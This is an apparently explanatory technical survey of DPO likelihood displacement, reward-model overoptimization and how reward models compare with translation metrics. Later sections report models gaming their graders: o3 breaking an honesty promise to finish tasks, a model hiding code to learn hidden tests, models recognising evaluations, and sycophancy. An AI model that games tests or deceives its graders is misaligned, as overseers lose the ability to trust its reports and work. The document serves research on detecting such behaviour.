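Tan and colleagues found an even stronger correlation, −0.97, for a model trained with direct preference optimization. They calculated the reward in that test from log [q(y)/p(y)], which contains −log p(y), so part of the correlation is built in.

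### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and other researchers introduced in 2023, trains directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. If a model π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where π_ref is the frozen original model. DPO assumes that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). This is the same formula that turns wins between systems into strengths. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, and the loss for one pair is

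−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if the preferred answer's own probability does not rise.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate the problem with three answers, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair has B preferred to A. These are two possible results, with invented final probabilities:

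| | B (preferred) | A (rejected) | C (not in the data) | DPO loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Result 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Result 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The losses are identical because B is four times as probable as A in both results. But in the second result, the model usually writes C, which nobody has compared with anything.

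In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss cannot rule out such results. They show that the loss also follows from a flawed version of the reinforcement learning problem, in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. When each prompt has only two answers in the dataset, some other answer very likely has at least as high a reward as both. If so, every optimal solution of the flawed problem reduces the probability of each of the two answers to at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its original value.

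The number 1/e comes from the penalty. If t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the penalty for that answer is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e. Both probabilities can fall when the penalty covers only two answers, but they cannot all fall when it covers every possible answer, because they must add up to 1.

### Where the lost probability goes

The proof allows both probabilities to fall but doesn't show that ordinary training makes them fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this in practice, using the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

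In the simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Both answers were single tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
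| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Other forms of "no"; "Yes" |

In the first row, the displacement was harmless despite the very large fall, because the model only changed its capitalization or spacing. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers also raised the probability of the opposite answer.

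The cause is how a model represents tokens. Each token has a list of numbers, and the model scores the token by multiplying each number by the matching number in its internal state and adding up the products. Suppose the lists are (2, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 3) for "Yes". Training toward "No" and away from "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between their lists, which is (0, 1) because the 2 they share cancels out.

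If only the internal state changes, the score of "Yes" rises by 3 units for every 1 unit that "No" rises, and the score of "Never" stays the same. A token becomes more probable only if its score rises by more than the average, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. If the current probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", the average rise is 1.15 units, so "No" becomes less probable even though its score rises, and only "Yes" becomes more probable.

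For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

S_w is the sum of the model's internal states over all tokens of the preferred answer, and S_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. A high score predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability during training. This was tested by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, drawn from a public preference dataset. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

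Likelihood displacement did serious harm when researchers trained models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two answers to each request, and the researchers labeled refusals as preferred. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training often made one refusal less likely in favor of another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT.

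Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred answers also prevented it but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on human-labeled pairs from a more varied set of models caused no displacement. The damage in this experiment therefore came from pairs that were too similar and a loss that did not keep the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

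### Why answers can improve while their likelihood falls

Many models trained with DPO write better answers despite displacement. In a typical measurement, *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers on a separate test set had fallen after training.

Im and colleagues found that a few tokens cause much of the fall in log-probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within an answer was typically around 10. A drop of 10 on one token makes the entire answer about 22,000 times less probable, even if every other token is as likely as before. When the model generates text, it can use a different word at that point and continue with an equally good answer. The probability of a whole reference answer is therefore a poor measure of how the model's own writing has changed.

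Likelihood also poorly predicts which of two answers people prefer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Most preference-trained models scored below 60 percent. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42 percent, or 54 percent after an adjustment for length. The adjustment matters because people often prefer the longer answer, which tends to have a lower total probability.

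Perfect training would have done much better. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, the optimum satisfies

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate that Zephyr could have ranked a median of 99 percent of the pairs correctly across a range of β values, without the length adjustment.

The starting model is the main obstacle. Let c be the log of π_ref(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_w | x), which is positive if the original model ranks the pair incorrectly. DPO corrects the ranking only when the loss on that pair falls to

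−log σ(βc)

or below. Suppose each answer has 200 tokens and the original model makes the rejected one more probable by an average of 0.1 nats per token. Then c is 20. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the ranking changes. For a pair that the original model already ranks correctly, training can lower the loss without having to change any ranking.

When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10 percent of its initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers. Later, as the model moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the judge's preference rate fell. A developer who chose a checkpoint by ranking accuracy would therefore have picked one from after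 the preference rate peaked. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a test of quality, because a model can rank two given texts correctly and still write badly.

### Too much likelihood

Preferred answers can lose too much probability, so training a model to keep them probable might help. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO and two related methods to train models with 7 and 35 billion parameters from the AI company Cohere. A separate reward model then compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other language models.

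The best results usually came at a medium likelihood for the preferred answers, not at the highest likelihood or the largest gap between preferred and rejected answers. With DPO, a very large gap coincided with worse answers after about 1,000 training steps. A curve that allowed quality to rise and then fall fit the results with about 25 percent less error than a straight line did.

How high the likelihood of preferred answers should be depends on the task. Models that gave these answers a higher likelihood did better on factual questions, while those that gave them a lower likelihood wrote more varied text. Some variety seemed to help with new prompts, but too much made answers worse.

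Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is that the entropy of these ten rises and then falls. With DPO, this fall often began when quality started to decline. They think that by then the preferred answer's tokens have become so improbable that unsuitable ones displace them. The second is a decline in the ten tokens' combined probability, so sampling will pick unlikely tokens more often. Developers can monitor both signs without new human ratings.

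This evidence comes from a reward model's scores, not people's, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimization in preference training. It tested DPO and two related methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and found consistent overoptimization at different amounts of KL divergence. Training without a separate reward model therefore still risks overoptimizing a reward.

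### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

The simplest remedy is to add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer to the DPO loss, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Shi and colleagues found that this controls likelihood but does not guarantee better answers, because the likelihood can still become too high. Newer methods try to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling without always pushing it up.

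Im and colleagues keep the combined probability of the two answers near its original value. Leaving out an adjustment for length, their penalty is

λ × (log {[π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x)] / [π_ref(y_w | x) + π_ref(y_l | x)]})²

In the three-answer example, A and B started with a combined probability of 0.70. Keeping that total while making B four times as probable as A gives 0.56 for B, 0.14 for A and an unchanged 0.30 for C. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test with an LLM judge, by more than 20 percent relative to the baseline, and scores on general benchmarks by more than 9 percent. It mostly restored probability to the few tokens that had lost the most.

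Pipano and colleagues instead replace t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest when an answer keeps its original probability. The resulting loss divides β by each answer's t, so β doubles for a preferred answer that loses half its probability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced displacement but produced answers only about as good as DPO's, which suggests that much of the displacement had been benign.

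Other methods change how a model learns from each pair:

- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected answer depending on the current probabilities of the two answers, so that training does not keep pushing down an answer that is already improbable.
- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs in training and introduces pairs in a planned order. On Llama-3-8B, it did better than two methods that add a likelihood term to DPO. The paper argues against discarding difficult pairs, as filtering by CHES score does.
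- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference. It looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so.

Filtering worked well for refusals because many pairs contained two answers of the same kind, and the difference between them taught the model little about safety. But similar answers can also differ in exactly the way a developer wants the model to learn, such as when one gives the right month in a contract and the other gives the wrong one. Discarding that pair would avoid displacement, but the model would not learn the distinction from it.

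### Telling expected divergence from harm

The following cases assume that the preference score is a fair measure of quality. If the reward model is wrong, the score can rise in any of these cases even as the text gets worse.

| Training and text scored | Model that supplies the probability | Likelihood | Preference or quality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning; held-out human answers | Fine-tuned model | Falls | Rises | Expected if the model becomes overconfident in good answers |
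| Reinforcement learning; the original model's text | Trained model | Falls | Rises | Expected; check other abilities for losses |
| Reinforcement learning; the trained model's text | Original model | Falls | Rises | Expected as the model moves toward higher reward |
| DPO; preferred answers, when equally good answers replace them | Trained model | Falls | Steady or rises | Usually harmless |
| DPO; preferred refusals, when harmful answers replace them | Trained model | Falls | Refusal rate falls, although the DPO loss improves | Harmful |
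| DPO with a strong likelihood term; preferred answers | Trained model | Rises | Rises, then may fall | Harmful once quality starts to fall |

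## Reward models: what the record of metrics predicts about them

A rising preference score shows improvement only if the reward model accurately predicts what people prefer. Reward models do nearly the same job as translation metrics, which researchers have tested for much longer. Those metrics tend to fail on unfamiliar text, on outputs of similar quality, and most of all when someone trains a model to score well on them. This suggests that reward models will fail in the same cases, and so far they mostly have.

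### Fitting scores to comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and, as with MetricX, make it output a single number, r(x, y), here for a prompt x and a response y. They then train it on pairs of responses between which a person has chosen, by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The symbols are the same as for direct preference optimization (DPO), with y_w as the preferred response and y_l as the other one. Suppose the model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4. It predicts that people will prefer the first with probability σ(0.8), or 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the rater preferred the first and 1.17 if the rater preferred the second. Each training step raises the score of the rater's choice relative to the other, and the change is larger when the prediction was wrong.

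The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so a high score means only that a response beats the alternatives, and the response may still be bad. The loss also doesn't measure how much better the winner was. If 70 percent of raters prefer one response, the difference that minimizes the loss is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whatever their reasons. A contract translation with the wrong month could therefore score as far below a good translation as one with a clumsy phrase, if the same share of raters rejected each.

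Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, used a version of this loss to train a translation metric. They had numerical human ratings as well, so they could require a wider gap between scores where the ratings were further apart:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

where m is the difference between the two ratings. With the same underlying network as COMET-22, which learned to predict the ratings themselves, this metric was about 3 percentage points more accurate at ranking the systems of WMT22 and about 1 point more accurate on segments. The likely reason is that a strict and a lenient annotator can disagree about a score but agree about which translation is better. The method needed one repair. Widening the gap between two scores always lowers the loss a little further, so the scores kept growing until Tan and Monz penalized any outside the range from −3 to 3.

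They also report consistent gains from replacing xCOMET with ReMedy as the reward for training translation models. They tested ReMedy only through WMT24, so their results don't show whether learning from comparisons would have prevented the poor results of trained metrics in 2025.

### One task, two research fields

Gehrmann argues that reward models and metrics are the same kind of program, since both take generated text and return a score meant to match human judgment. Yet the people who build them seldom cite each other's work. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of their cited works for words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10 percent of citations went from one field to the other. Keywords are a crude way to classify papers, but the pattern was stable across years.

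To find out whether the separation has a cost, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, the 2022 version with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick the translation that people rated higher, and these are the percentages correct on the difficult pairs:

| Model | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
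| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The benchmark's creators concluded that difficult translations call for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any translation metrics. For translation into Chinese, a small, old metric already outperformed everything they tested.

The test is a good reason to include existing metrics as baselines but only a weak reason to prefer them. CometKiwi is clearly best in only one of the table's four columns, roughly ties in another, and does badly on translation into English. The table compares it with general-purpose language models, not models fitted to preference pairs, and language models have improved since. At WMT26, the best LLM judges were far more accurate than CometKiwi.

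Gehrmann's second experiment gave language models a test designed for metrics. The models had to decide whether an article supported a summary, using 7,793 examples from the SEAHORSE dataset. A metric trained on SEAHORSE ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the human answers, while the best language model reached 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89 percent of the summaries, compared with 73 percent agreement between human raters. The two models probably share some errors, since they match each other better than they match people. However, the trained metric had learned from the same pool of annotators, which gave it an advantage, and Gehrmann acknowledges that it may have picked up quirks in their labels.

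### A learned reward compared with ROUGE

The first large test of a reward model against an older metric was OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and fitted reward models to them. They then used ROUGE and each reward model to pick the best of N sampled summaries, and had people judge the picks. As N grew, the summaries picked by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than those picked by any of the reward models.

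Reinforcement learning on the reward model worked even better. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked how often each score matched people's preference between two summaries. ROUGE matched it about 57 percent of the time when both summaries came from models trained by imitation, but only about 50 percent of the time, or chance, when both came from the model trained on human feedback. On the latter summaries, log-probability under the imitation model was also no better than chance, while the reward model matched people's preference 62 percent of the time. ROUGE thus stopped predicting preferences once the summaries were good, as also happened with news summaries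 by GPT-3.

Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of their reward model to train a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties, then had people compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

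### How far a reward model can be pushed

Tracing this rise and fall precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

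Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy score among n, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α is roughly the early gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is known to be log n − (n − 1)/n, so no one has to measure it. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions for n up to 60,000 matched the results well.

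The following values are for invented coefficients:

| d | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.1 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 15 | −7.50 | −1.25 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), here 5, and returns to zero at d = α/β, here 10. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), here about 4.5. With the best-of-n value of β = 0.1, it would not peak until d reached about 8,100, so the β values of the two curves are not comparable. Reaching a distance of 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, far more than is practical. A developer using best-of-n with a reward model this robust would therefore never see the decline, but would see it if β were larger.

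Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline, because with normally distributed errors, as in the earlier selection example, true quality still rises with the score, even though part of every gain is false. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Optimizing a larger language model against the same proxy brought a smaller gain, though the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

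*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The same curve appears with a different method and a different judge, so it is less likely to be a result specific to OpenAI's setup.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat each possible response as having a normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method of using M comparisons within a KL budget of K can gain more than

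σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26, and a million allow 4.45. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37 percent.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached rose almost exactly in line with √(log M). On that curve, half of the total improvement comes by 10,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the pattern of sharply diminishing returns.

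All these curves measure how well one model imitates another. If the gold model and the proxies share errors, the experiments understate the danger. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Hurried raters who accept persuasive wrong answers would create such a difference, and collecting more of their ratings would not remove it.

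### Length and style

A reward model can turn a harmless correlation, such as the one between length and quality, into a target. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so for 82.8 percent of the edits, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1 percent of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6 percent for the reward model and 76.4 percent for people. The model had learned a bias toward length along with something real about content. It scored the original summary above a version that swapped the roles of the people in the story 97.2 percent of the time.

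The models trained on this reward wrote longer summaries. After adjusting for length, people preferred the largest model's summaries to the references 65 percent of the time, about 5 points less than before the adjustment, so most of the improvement did not come from length. The reference summaries in that dataset were 24 to 48 tokens long, and the task set a limit of 48, which left little room for padding. A chatbot's answers have no such limit, and Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized models wrote very long answers where people would have wanted short ones.

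Correcting for length is difficult. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length penalty in the training objective. The penalty changed the tradeoff between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimization remained and may have become worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length.

Other biases resemble those of human raters and LLM judges. Gehrmann's survey lists studies in which reward models or judges favored confident or wordy answers, or good style over correct content, and others in which models learned during training to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Some of these biases, such as the preference for a confident tone, may come directly from the raters.

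### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning how often it gives the highest score to the response that people preferred. The history of metrics is a reason for caution, because accuracy depends on which responses the benchmark contains. On the translation benchmark that Gehrmann used, nearly every model was almost perfect on the easy pairs, and differences appeared only on the hard ones. No benchmark yet contains the most important responses, which are the ones the new model will write after training.

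Several studies in Gehrmann's survey found a poor match between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the model trained on it. Ivison and other researchers suggested in 2024 that the benchmarks cover too few kinds of task. In 2025, Frick and other researchers found that a reward model's worst results predicted the trained model's quality better than its average did. An invented example shows why this is plausible:

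| | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 84% |
| Reward model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A has the higher average, but its scores for advice are no better than chance. Training on A would still reinforce whatever happens to raise those scores, such as length, and the effect could spread to the trained model's other answers.

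Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example of the KL-penalized optimum, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 raised the probability of the best output from 0.10 to 0.34. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would have ranked the three outputs in the same order but raised that probability only to 0.12. Razin and colleagues argued in 2025 that a good reward model therefore needs enough variance in its scores as well as accuracy. The scores must vary among the responses that the model in training writes, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

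Multiplying all the rewards by ten would fix the invented example, but it would not help where the small differences are mostly noise, because it would enlarge the noise too. Group relative policy optimization can enlarge noise in the same way when it divides by the standard deviation of nearly equal scores. Gehrmann recommends that benchmarks also test whether the size of a score difference is meaningful, as translation researchers do when they compare differences in metric scores with differences in human ratings.

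### Models that learn what the grader wants

So far, models have learned to exploit flaws in a score without needing any information about it. The model that wrote its translation twice for MetricX did so because repetition had earned a reward before. A more capable model could instead learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

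Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this rule in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that acts to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer's intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, the researchers instilled false beliefs by fine-tuning one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one kind of behavior and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behavior between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

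Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not have been enough, because a model that learns that graders like a certain coding style might reasonably infer that users like it too. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained models to please a known authority, such as users or the grader, and confirmed that the measurement correctly identified that authority.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

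| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. On average across 14 coding tests, it also sided with the grader more often on neutral matters of coding style. Its behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the trained version.

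The size of the trend varied between tests, all of which involved coding, and safety training might have changed the result. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code checker, not a reward model fitted to human preferences. Still, the finding adds a risk that is absent from the record of metrics. A perfect score on the training tasks would not have removed the problem, because a model that follows the grader behaves well only where it predicts that a grader will reward good behavior.

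### Texts that experts find hard to judge

A reward model can only learn distinctions that its raters can make. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined the judging of AI safety research proposals, a task where raters may not be able to make them. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53 percent before the discussion, 68 percent for revised choices they felt strongly about, and 77 percent for the final 92 pairs of proposals, whose scores differed by at least two points. In the summarization study, labelers agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77 percent of the time without selecting for clear cases.

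The highest-scoring language model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60 percent of the pairs. Most other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's result may be partly luck. The test is too small to rank the models, but it gives no sign that general progress has made them better judges of research.

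Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how closely each one answers it. The reviews by both the researchers and the models may also have been too limited. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used few tokens and had no web search. Longer reviews might raise both figures, but they would also make each label more expensive, and training a reward model requires thousands of labels.

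### Which safeguards help

Averaging several reward models is one of the simplest defenses. If m models have errors of equal variance ν² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

ν² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With five models and ρ = 0.5, the variance falls by 40 percent. With ρ = 0.9, it falls by only 8 percent, and a flaw common to all five remains in full. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimization. The title of one states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The best results for translation came from combining neural and word-overlap metrics, which have different weaknesses. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons are unlikely to differ that much.

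A KL penalty keeps the model near the text on which the reward model was accurate, but in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it acted only like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, models trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, and the penalty just made training settle at a smaller divergence. They caution that other training settings might change this result. KL divergence is also a poor measure of danger, since a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior and a large one may affect only the wording. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement.

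Early stopping is equally effective, but developers can't use the reward model's own score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising past the peak. A rough guide, from the theory of Aouad and colleagues, is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much preference data would justify about 4.6 more nats. Developers still need human judgments of models from several stages of training to find the right starting level.

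Fresh preference data addresses the main cause of the decline, because people then judge the kind of text that the model has begun to write. Gao and colleagues calculated what this could achieve if a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. The gain in gold score increases by

β × d × log k

For the reinforcement learning curve in the table, four stages would raise the gain at d = 5 from 1.78 to 4.55. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, so the real benefit is probably smaller. It also leaves the error due to noise unchanged. The subtitle-translation study *RIVAL* used the same remedy.

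A separate evaluator can reveal that training has gone too far if its errors differ from those of the reward. The metric interference at WMT25 shows the risk of using an evaluator closely related to the reward. Human raters are the safest choice, and prediction-powered evaluation can make estimates from a small number of their ratings slightly more precise. Even an independent evaluator has limits when a model tailors its answers to its grader. Højmark and colleagues observed models that recognized a test of this tendency and chose the answer they inferred was expected.

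Rubrics split a general preference into specific questions, such as whether an answer cites a source or follows a required format. According to Gehrmann, Google lists rubric-based scores among the signals used to train Gemini 2.5. Like MQM, a rubric shows why a response scored badly, and several separate criteria are harder to satisfy with a single trick. But the criteria need clear definitions, and even "hallucination" means different things in different papers. Gehrmann also cites two studies in which the amount of detail in a judge's instructions made little difference, which suggests that a judge may apply its own criteria whatever the rubric contains.

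When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, a developer can often do without a reward model, and style and length cannot change the result. But the program checks only what it was written to test. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Translation allows only partial checks, such as those in *Mending the Holes*, which can supplement a learned score but not replace it.

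### Where the comparison with metrics fails

Translation metrics have an easier task than reward models. A translation has a source text that determines its meaning and roughly its length, and often a reference too. If a translated contract gives the wrong month, an annotator can mark the error and penalize it. A request for advice or a short story has no source or reference, and two excellent responses may have little in common. Even with a source text, translation metrics were less accurate in many tests without a reference, so reward models for open-ended tasks are probably less reliable than the translation results suggest.

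Reward models also have to handle a much wider range of tasks. A translation metric scores one kind of text, usually for one or two qualities, while the same reward model may have to score a poem, a medical answer and a refusal to help with a crime. Researchers can usefully measure COMET's accuracy on English–Czech news, but a single accuracy figure for a general reward model averages over tasks on which it may be excellent or useless.

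The earlier formula F = Y + b assumes that each text has a single true quality Y. This is reasonable for translation, because translators who work slowly and carefully tend to reach similar judgments. But Gehrmann notes that people with different cultures and experiences can disagree sharply about a chatbot's answer, and that companies set different policies on what a model should refuse. A reward model that is accurate for one company can therefore be wrong for another, and whoever builds a public benchmark has to choose one set of preferences before calling any score an error.
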